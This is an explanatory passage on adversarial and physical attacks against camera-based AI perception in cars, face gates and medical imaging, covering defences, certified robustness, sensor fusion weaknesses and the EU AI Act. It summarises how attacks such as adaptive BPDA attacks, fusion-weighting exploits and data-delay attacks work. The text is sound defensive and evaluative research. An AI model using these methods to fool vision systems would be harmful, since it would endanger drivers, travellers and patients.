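In a solid stripe, most damaged rows have damaged neighbours, so the same repair would fail. The attacker also loses control over where the light appears, which hinders attacks that need a particular pattern of stripes. But neighbouring rows then show different moments, so a passing car would have ragged edges.

Anomaly detection looks for readings that should not occur. A camera that merges several exposures can discard one that does not fit the others. This worked in every simulated night scene in the pulsed-light study. Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy circuit that picks up electromagnetic interference as easily as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity the sensor measures. Anything it records must be interference. The black-pixel alarm uses the same idea. An alarm does not restore the picture, so the system still needs a safe response, such as slowing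 down or relying on another sensor.

None of these defences would have stopped the intruder who inserted a stop sign into a car's video, because the lens and sensor worked normally. Defending against that attack requires authentication, which lets the computer reject data that did not come from the real camera.

Redundant sensors are the most expensive option in the comparison. Software compares their readings and discards outliers, which works only if enough of the sensors are still reliable. Xiao and colleagues point out that interference travelling along a cable can reach all the redundant sensors at once. They suggest a cheaper alternative: building several moving parts with different natural frequencies into one motion sensor, so that a single tone cannot disturb them all. This could protect an image stabiliser against sound.

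### Training the network on attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence for the interpretation stage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, write its goal as

minimise over θ: E[ max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where x′ can be any image within the permitted distance of the original x. The inner part searches for the most damaging version of each training picture, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ so that even this version gets the correct label y.

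The inner search makes training slow. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra gradient calculations, so each update of the weights takes about 11 times as long as in ordinary training. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) puts the usual increase at 3 to 30 times. Wang and colleagues started with a phase of ordinary training, which reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by 8–25%.

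Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

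In July 2026, Bunzel, in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the standard public ranking. These were the most robust ones:

| Collection | ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Normal accuracy | Best normal accuracy of any conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so better ones may exist outside it.

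This is a big improvement on conventional networks, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to almost zero, but the attack still changes about a fifth of the labels these models would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small pictures in 100 classes, the best model is only 44.78% accurate under attack.

The last two columns show that the robust models are less accurate on unaltered pictures, by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the robust model makes 6.4 errors per 100 unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5 for the best conventional model. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design and training data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with a conventional one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, though these averages include older and weaker models. For a company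 that expects few attacks, several extra errors per 100 ordinary pictures could easily do more harm than the attacks would.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used in the test. In tests by Reznik and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one network labelled 48.4% correctly after 100 steps of PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, with the same ε of 4/255. A future attack could lower the figure again. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing tool that measures perturbations in several ways, for example by the largest change to any pixel and by the total length of the change, and reports that this exposes failures that a single measure misses.

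Adversarial training is hard to add to a finished product. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that it does not suit systems that reuse a large trained network with its weights fixed. Retraining only the last layers does not solve this problem, at least on CIFAR-10, where networks became robust only if the early layers were adversarially trained.

### Cleaning the picture before classification

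Input purification tries to remove the perturbation from a picture before it reaches the network. Simple methods compress the picture as a JPEG, blur it or reduce the number of colours. Newer ones use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. Developers can add this step to almost any classifier without retraining it.

Purification often looks much more effective than it is, because many tests assume an attacker who does not know about it. An adaptive attacker calculates the perturbation for the whole system, including the cleaning step. If that step has no usable gradient, the attacker can use a method called BPDA, which replaces the step with a simple approximation in the calculation, sometimes just by assuming that it changes nothing. If the step is random, the attacker averages over many runs, much as physical attacks average over many views.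 In *DRIFT* (2025), adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of systems that used JPEG compression or random transformations to close to zero.

The evidence on diffusion models is less complete. The *DRIFT* experiments could not include a full adaptive attack on DiffPure, a well-known diffusion defence, because the attack needed too much memory. An attacker with more memory may be able to run it, so the missing test should not be taken as evidence that DiffPure is robust.

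### Turning the picture back into raw data

The method in *All You Need is RAW* uses camera processing to clean the picture. Zhang, Dong and Heide reasoned that a perturbation fits poorly with the patterns that real lenses, colour filters and sensors leave in raw data. Their program first uses a neural network, F, to convert the finished picture into an imitation of a raw image. It then converts this raw image back in two ways, with a second neural network, G, and with a conventional ISP, S, and mixes the results:

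cleaned picture = 0.7 × G(F(x)) + 0.3 × S(F(x))

The networks learned from 20,000 pairs of raw and finished pictures, taken with a phone and a professional camera. They saw no adversarial examples in training. With the classifier ResNet-101 and ImageNet pictures, the share of correct labels was:

| Cleaning method | PGD, ε = 4/255 | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.74% | 0.08% |
| TVM, a smoothing method | 44.35% | 6.39% |
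| HGD, a denoising network | 50.05% | 0.03% |
| Conversion to raw data and back | 66.17% | 38.85% |

The PGD attacks targeted the classifier without any cleaning, so the first column applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence. In the second column, which is the more realistic test, the raw-data method lost over 27 points but still did far better than the others. This result needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues tested their own method and modified it slightly for BPDA.

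Two further experiments suggest that raw data do help. When the team converted pictures only part of the way back, to the ISP's final tone adjustment, accuracy under PGD was 50.91%. When they trained the networks on artificial raw images, made by rearranging finished pictures into a colour mosaic and adding noise, accuracy was 47.29%. Passing pictures through a mosaic is therefore not enough by itself. But networks trained on artificial data may also rebuild pictures less well, which would lower accuracy even without an attack.

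No independent group appears to have published an adaptive test of this method since, and related work gives reasons to doubt it. The design includes the conventional ISP partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but an attacker can get round this by using a neural network that imitates the ISP, as Phan and colleagues did. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) used the same technique to alter raw data so that a different picture appeared after the ISP had processed the data and software had shrunk the image. If an attacker can alter the raw data, the assumption that raw data are trustworthy no longer holds.

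The method should also do little against stickers. In a photograph, the lens and sensor leave the same traces on a sticker as on the sign beneath it, so a faithful conversion would preserve both. Zhao and colleagues note that some newer patch and projector attacks already simulate the ISP while optimising the pattern, which prepares the pattern for this kind of processing.

### Guarantees against small changes

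Tests can only show that a network withstands the attacks that researchers have tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

One way to obtain a certificate is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. Suppose it outputs a single number f(x), which is positive for "stop sign" and negative for "no stop sign", and let K be the most that this number can change per unit of change in the image. The label then stays the same for every change shorter than

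r = |f(x)| / K

If f(x) is 0.6 and K is 1, the attacker needs a change with a length of at least 0.6.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, lets the classifier label each copy and outputs the most frequent label. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the certified radius as

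r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious estimate of how often the most frequent label occurs, and p₂ is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With a σ of 0.5, a p₁ of 0.9 and a p₂ of 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Because p₁ and p₂ come from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Stronger noise can extend the radius but also makes the pictures harder to classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothing tends to perform poorly with a classifier that has not learned to handle noise.

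Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the first approach and scaled it up to networks with as many as two billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly and for which it can also prove the chosen radius:

| Collection | Radius | Normal accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
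| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was also trained on computer-generated pictures. On ImageNet, the result at a radius of 1 was 8 points better than in earlier work of this type, but the network mislabels most pictures even without an attack.

These radii measure the length of the whole change, so they are not comparable with ε. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change with a length of 1, spread evenly, alters each colour value by

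1 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0026

or about two thirds of a brightness step. The AutoAttack test on ImageNet allowed four steps per value, a length of up to 6.1. A sticker that covers 2% of the picture and changes the colour values there by half the brightness range has a length of about 27. Today's certificates are therefore far too small to cover stickers.

### A proof about the wrong picture

A larger certified radius would not protect against false images, because the certificate only covers changes to the image the network received. If an intruder forges a stop sign in the video, a valid certificate may show that no small change would alter the label "stop sign", even though there is no sign on the road. If glare has erased a real sign, a certificate might likewise show that the answer "no sign" is stable.

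Adversarial training has the same limit, but it can help when an attack uses the camera to exploit a weakness in the network. A developer could replace the small pixel changes in the inner search with simulated stripes or lens reflections, so that the network learns to recognise a mug behind faint stripes. This can work only if the mug is still recognisable in the picture.

Purification could even do harm here. A diffusion model replaces damaged areas with whatever usually appears in such pictures, so a street scene with a missing sign might come out looking normal. It is safer to check the image for evidence of an attack before purifying it.

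Conversely, protections for the sensing stage don't prevent failures of interpretation. A shielded camera with authenticated data and a randomised shutter will accurately capture a stop sign with stickers on it, but the network may still mislabel the sign.

### How much does a second channel help?

A second camera or a second classifier seems an obvious safeguard, but its value depends on whether the two fail for the same reason. Suppose a sticker fools one channel in 80% of cases. If the second channel is equally vulnerable but fails independently, both fail in

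0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of cases. If they always fail together, both still fail in 80%, and the second channel has achieved nothing. Between these extremes, with equal failure rates p and a correlation ρ between the failures, the joint rate is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 72%.

Two identical cameras that feed the same network will almost always fail together on a sticker, because both capture it from nearly the same position. Two classifiers that share one camera have the same problem with glare, because both receive the same ruined picture. A second classifier may help against stickers, but networks often share weaknesses, as the infrared-shadow experiment showed.

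A second channel is most useful when each channel is fairly robust by itself. If each fails 80% of the time, both fail together in at least 60% of cases, even if their failures are independent, because each works only 20% of the time. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail together in 1% of cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% if their failures always coincide.

The rule for combining the channels matters as well. The 64% applies to a car that stops if either channel reports a stop sign. If the car stops only when both report one, independent channels fail in 96% of cases. A majority vote among three independent channels would fail in

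3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%

of cases, which is worse than a single channel. Stopping at any single report is the best rule against attacks that hide a sign, but it makes false signs easier, because the attacker then has to fool only one channel.

### When one sensor decides the result

Cars can combine cameras with other kinds of sensor, a method called sensor fusion. Different kinds of sensor are less likely to share a weakness, but the software may rely on some more than others. Xiao and colleagues describe two studies in which attackers exploited this imbalance. In one, a system estimated its tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer, and false readings from a single dominant sensor were enough to change the estimate. In the other, an automated car combined satellite positioning with motion sensors and a laser rangefinder. When the other two were highly uncertain, the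 car relied mainly on satellite positioning, so a false satellite signal could control the estimate.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Fusion programs commonly weight each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. Suppose satellite positioning and the rangefinder both have an expected error of 1 metre, and an attacker shifts the satellite position by 10 metres. Each has half the weight, so the combined position is wrong by 5 metres. If the rangefinder's expected error then rises to 3 metres, the weight of the satellite position becomes

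1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9

and the combined position is wrong by 9 metres. The program does exactly what it should with honest sensors. An attacker only has to wait for a place where the other sensors work badly.

Unlike these two studies, *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked a camera, and it found that an attack can succeed without targeting the sensor that contributes most. The team tested six systems that detect objects with cameras and a laser rangefinder. The rangefinder normally contributes more to this task, since systems that use it alone clearly outperform systems that use only cameras. The team altered the camera images with patches and left the rangefinder data untouched. Patches on a target object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 across the six fusion systems and one camera-only system. In two of the fusion systems, a patch on the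 road or another part of the background also made the system miss nearby objects. Detection accuracy for these two systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

This is because most of these systems merge the features from both sensors inside one neural network, so misleading camera features can corrupt the merged result. The arithmetic for two channels does not apply to such a system, because it has no separate second answer to compare. A system with two complete detectors could at least detect disagreements between them, although a rangefinder that can confirm a pedestrian cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign.

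An attacker can also design one object to fool several sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that misled cameras and laser rangefinders at the same time and evaded every fusion-based detector tested. A later study used a single object to fool cameras, rangefinders and radar all at once.

Fusion adds a weakness because data from different sensors must match in time. The survey cites an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the rangefinder's data by a single frame reduced the accuracy of three-dimensional object detection by 88.5%. Delaying the camera's data by three frames reduced a measure of object tracking by 73%. Shielding and adversarial training do not address such an attack, since every measurement can be accurate but late. The system would need time stamps that an attacker cannot forge.

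## How far can automated decisions based on images be trusted?

A wrong label does no harm until something acts on it. In a self-driving car, the label first passes through programs that combine sensor data, track objects, predict how they will move and plan a route. Any of these programs can correct the error or make it worse, so a classifier's error rate is a poor guide to how often the car would do something dangerous.

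Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, observe that studies thoroughly test whether an attack achieves its immediate goal but rarely establish how it affects safety. A few studies have produced dangerous manoeuvres but have not shown how many traffic situations would lead to them.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analyses 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, it presents a graph that leads from the physical attack, through errors in the software, to a consequence such as a collision. Each link holds only under certain conditions. For example, a patch that hides a vehicle from the camera leads to a collision only if no other sensor detects the vehicle, the patch works in nearly every frame and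 the vehicle is close.

The same program can absorb one error and enlarge another:

| Part of the system | How it can absorb an error | How it can enlarge an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Another sensor still detects the object | The attacked sensor dominates the result |
| Tracking | It keeps an object through a few missed frames | It drops an object whose label keeps changing |
| Prediction | It smooths movements and ignores nearly stationary objects | It turns a small error in position into an expected collision |
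| Maps and positioning | A map supplies a sign that the camera missed | A wrong position displaces every object around the car |
| Planning and control | Safety checks block clearly unsafe commands | Small errors pass the checks |

Tracking shows why success in single frames can mislead. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row. The stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames would then hide it for a given run of ten frames with a probability of

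0.635¹⁰ ≈ 1%

At the indoor rate of 85%, the probability would be about 20%, and at 99% it would be about 90%. These estimates assume that the frames are independent. Successive frames look alike, so misses probably come in clusters, and both probabilities are likely to be too low.

An attacker can also exploit the car's tracker. In one recorded driving scene, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it discarded the original car and the record of its movements. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system made no prediction for a vehicle it was still detecting. A wrong label can therefore do some of the same damage as a missing object, and the attacker needs less control to produce it. However, the team changed the labels directly, and a different tracker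 might have kept the car.

A false object has to appear close to the car to make it brake hard, but nearby objects fill more pixels and are harder to disguise or fake. A false vehicle further away may still make the car brake if the software predicts that it will cross the car's path. In one demonstration, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimate of its own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. This could have happened even if every camera image was accurate and every object was labelled correctly.

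Complete driving systems also contain simple safeguards that laboratory versions leave out. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a neural network to predict another vehicle's path only if the vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. It may make no prediction at all for objects that barely move. One published attack makes software expect a parked car to drive off, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would not make a prediction for the parked car.

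Researchers still know little about how often combining sensors stops an attack. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the analysis, only four had been tested on systems that combine sensors. The graphs don't fill this gap, because they show which paths are possible but not how likely each one is. Fifteen specialists who reviewed the graphs found them largely correct, but only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty.

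Maps can make up for a missed sign, though probably not for a temporary one at roadworks. Roadside transmitters could in principle confirm what a sign means, but Kühr and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied this defence.

The analysis so far covers only cars with separate programs for each task. In other systems, one neural network turns images directly into driving commands. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe a trend towards such designs and towards cars that rely on cameras alone. They argue that an error in perception rarely stays isolated, because the results of perception feed into planning and control with little or no human oversight. That claim is too strong for a car with several sensors and a tracker, because an attack on it has to meet many conditions. It is more plausible for a single network, which has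 no separate tracker or map to check its output against.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the success rate across 30 test combinations was only 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

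One likely reason is that three of the four cars, once they had recognised a sign, kept it in memory until they had passed it, even if the camera no longer detected it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must prevent recognition during the whole approach, whereas a false sign may need to be recognised only briefly to stay in memory.

A simplified calculation shows how large this difference can be. Let p be the chance that an attack works in one frame and n the number of frames during the approach. If the frames are independent and a single recognition is enough to store a sign, the chances of success are

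hiding a real sign: pⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system stores a sign after detecting it in any one of 20 frames, an attack that hides the sign in 85% of frames succeeds only about 4% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of frames succeeds about 88% of the time. Real systems may require several matching frames before they store a sign, which would make false signs harder to create.

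The low overall rate is weak evidence that the cars' neural networks were robust. The attacks had been designed for research models, so many may have failed because they did not transfer to the cars' networks, regardless of what the cars had stored in memory. An attacker who designs signs for commercial systems may do better. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, although the researchers did not know how the system's model worked.

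Whether an attack on a classifier succeeds or fails doesn't prove whether a car is safe. If it succeeds, the car's memory, a map or another sensor may still correct the label. An attack that rarely works in single frames may still make the car store a false sign in its memory, and the car can also go wrong when every label is right. Researchers have to test the complete vehicle in enough situations to show how often the attack leads to harm.

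### What a human reviewer can correct

Many organisations ask a person to check a system's decisions. A reviewer who sees only the recorded image, like a reference observer, can correct the system's label for a stop sign with stickers on it. But the reviewer can't tell which sign glare has hidden, and would confirm a stop sign that an intruder had forged in the video.

The forgery is the most dangerous of these cases, because the reviewer's agreement looks like independent confirmation but rests on the same false image. To catch the forgery, the reviewer would need another source, such as a second camera, a map or a person at the scene.

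A reviewer also has to receive the right cases. A company may save time by passing on only the decisions about which the model is uncertain, but a model under attack can be very confident, as the early experiments with altered digits showed. Checking a random sample of confident decisions helps only if the sample is large. If an attacker manipulates five decisions and a reviewer checks 1% of all decisions at random, the chance of checking at least one of the five is

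1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

Drivers have only seconds to notice and correct an automated system's error. In cars with conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may stop controlling the car but must take over when alerted. If the system's confidence stays high during an attack, it may never issue that alert.

### Do drivers recognise an attack?

Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners in the United States for *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023). They showed participants a normal stop sign and an altered one, as well as a clean road and one with a patch designed to mislead lane-keeping software. Without being told about the attacks, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they and a car's AI system would recognise the sign or the lane lines, and how safely each would drive.

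People noticed the difference between the normal and altered pictures, and generally trusted themselves more than the AI. But even for the altered pictures, their average ratings of the AI were above the middle of the scale. They overestimated its ability to find the lane on the altered road more than its ability to recognise the altered sign. The road patch looks like ordinary dirt, which drivers deal with every day, and people may have assumed that the software could deal with it too.

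Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long. In one, the patch took effect after five seconds, and the car left its lane and hit a truck. In the other, the car overshot a stop sign without an accident. Of the 43 people who saw the crash, 28 blamed a fault or confusion in the AI, and several mistook the patch for ice. Of the 57 who saw the stop-sign video, only 13 thought that the AI had failed to stop or that a person had intervened, and three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. Neither group thought an attack was the likely cause.

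People who saw the stop-sign video trusted the AI more than those who saw the crash video, and the difference was clearer after the videos than before. Both videos showed a successful attack on the car's vision, so people seem to have judged the system by the damage they saw. That damage is a poor guide to the system's weaknesses, because missing the same sign can lead to a crash or to nothing, depending on the traffic.

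In one respect, the study probably underestimates how much drivers would notice. Zhang, Chen and Xiong acknowledge that the sign's size and angle in the video may have hidden the alterations. Many human drivers also overshoot stop signs, so viewers may not have regarded overshooting as an error. However, participants only had to watch, whereas a driver in an automated car might be looking elsewhere and so notice less. A driving simulator would better test the effects of both visibility and attention.

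Most people who saw the crash (34 of 43) wanted the car to give some kind of alert. In the other group, 20 of 57 wanted it to state that it had detected a stop sign. This second idea would help even when the software hasn't detected its own failure. If the display reports a speed limit while the driver is looking at a stop sign, the driver might notice the contradiction. Unlike a reviewer in an office, the driver can compare the system's answer with the real scene, and so can catch failures of both sensing and interpretation.

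### Faces and medical images

A face-recognition system at a gate may decide from a single picture or a few, so it often has nothing like the car's tracker. An attacker at the gate also has time to adjust a disguise and try again. In an online identity check, the attacker may even supply the image file.

Human review at a gate usually catches only wrongful rejections. Rejected travellers go to an officer, who can look at their faces and documents. If the system wrongly accepts someone, the gate opens and nobody checks. The electromagnetic interference that made one program reject every genuine pair would cause long queues, but an attack that produced a single false match could go unnoticed.

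In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined papers that tested physical attacks on computer vision with human participants. Many of these papers described their attacks as "real world", but they gave few details about the participants, and their physical tests were minimal and often served only as a demonstration. Albert and colleagues consider this an ethical problem as well as a scientific one, because results from an unrepresentative group may leave other people at risk.

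The face-recognition experiment with electromagnetic interference shows how much the choice of people can matter. One commercial program failed on every disturbed frame for 11 of the 50 participants. If the team had tested only three of these 50 people, chosen at random, the chance of including none of the 11 would have been

(39 × 38 × 37) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 47%

A small test would therefore have missed the problem almost half the time. If the three people tested had been colleagues of similar age and skin colour, the result would have been even less informative about everyone else. Skin colour can affect both sensing and interpretation, because darker skin reflects less light to the camera and a network may have learned from fewer pictures of dark-skinned people.

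Medicine usually leaves more time for checks than driving does. A radiologist can compare a scan with earlier ones, order another or wait for a laboratory result. But a specialist's reading of a scan is a less reliable standard for judging an automated system than a driver's reading of a stop sign. A scan can also look correct when sensing has failed. A neural network that reconstructs a scan from incomplete measurements could replace a small tumour with plausible tissue. Rereading the image would not reveal this, so the hospital would have to repeat the scan or use a different program to reconstruct the image from the original measurements.

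Human review can therefore be trusted most when the reviewer has evidence besides the recorded image and enough time to use it. A radiologist often has both. A driver can see the road but has little time, and an automatic gate may have no reviewer.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The most direct legal requirement for such systems is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum figure. A provider could therefore report high accuracy on ordinary pictures for a network that fails on nearly every attacked one, although the system would still have to meet the separate cybersecurity requirement.

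That requirement explicitly covers the interpretation stage. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples or model evasion, defined in the law as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article covers sensing less clearly. It requires resilience to faults and to attempts by unauthorised people to change a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Aiming a lamp at the lens would be such an attempt if the camera counts as part of the AI system, but a provider that sells only the software might argue that the camera merely supplies its input.

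Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these subjects and difficulties in putting them into practice. They point out that both deliberate attacks and ordinary changes in the data can alter a model's output. The Act deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, but a company that finds an overexposed picture may not know whether an attacker's lamp or the sun caused it, so it would be sensible to test for both.

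The high-risk rules do not yet apply. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The annotated text of Article 15 on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives two starting dates, which affect the three fields differently:

| Field | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Remote identification of people by their faces | Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 |
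| Systems that only confirm a claimed identity | Exempt from the high-risk category for biometrics |
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | Article 15 applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Article 15 does not apply directly |

The second row includes the face check that unlocks a phone. Cars belong to a group of products with their own safety laws, and the EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products. The Omnibus moved machinery into that group. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, the Commission must transfer the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

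### Standards for cars and biometrics

ISO/SAE 21434, the main cybersecurity standard for cars, describes how a manufacturer should identify threats and rate each one by its impact and feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. The manufacturer combines the two ratings into a risk level and decides how to respond. The standard covers attacks on both sensing and interpretation, provided that the manufacturer includes the camera and the neural network in the analysis.

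Kühr and colleagues used this standard to classify the attacks in their survey because the original studies were hard to compare, as each made different assumptions about the attacker. They also offer a tool that lets other researchers repeat the rating. A common scale is useful because the most sophisticated attack is not necessarily the greatest risk. Blinding a camera, for example, takes far less knowledge and access than altering its video.

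The accuracy of such a rating depends on the evidence behind it. A manufacturer that estimates an attack's impact by testing a single classifier may overrate an attack that the car's memory would compensate for, or underrate one that the tracker would amplify.

ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks on biometric systems in which someone presents something false to the sensor, such as a mask or a photograph of another person. Part 3 describes how to test whether a system detects these attacks. Testers report how often the system accepts an attack as genuine and how often it rejects a genuine person as an attack. Both rates are needed because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

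The standard covers what happens at the capture device, so it applies to a printed face held up to a camera but not to an altered file inserted after the camera. This boundary depends on where the attacker intervenes, which doesn't match the division between sensing and interpretation. With a printed face, the camera records the image accurately, but the software mistakes it for a living person. Electromagnetic interference fits the standard poorly, because the attacker may present a real face while disturbing the camera's electronics.

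NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives researchers and companies common terms for attacks on machine learning and for possible defences, but it doesn't impose requirements. Its category of evasion attacks covers adversarial examples, including physical ones such as altered road signs. Because it classifies attacks on models, it is much more useful for failures of interpretation than for failures of sensing, such as a saturated sensor or a disturbed readout.

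A company could follow all of these texts and still test its camera, classifier and human reviewers only separately. The AI Act's rule on human review has a similar gap. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A second person makes it more likely that someone will notice when the software has confused two faces, but adds little protection if both people see only the same falsified picture.
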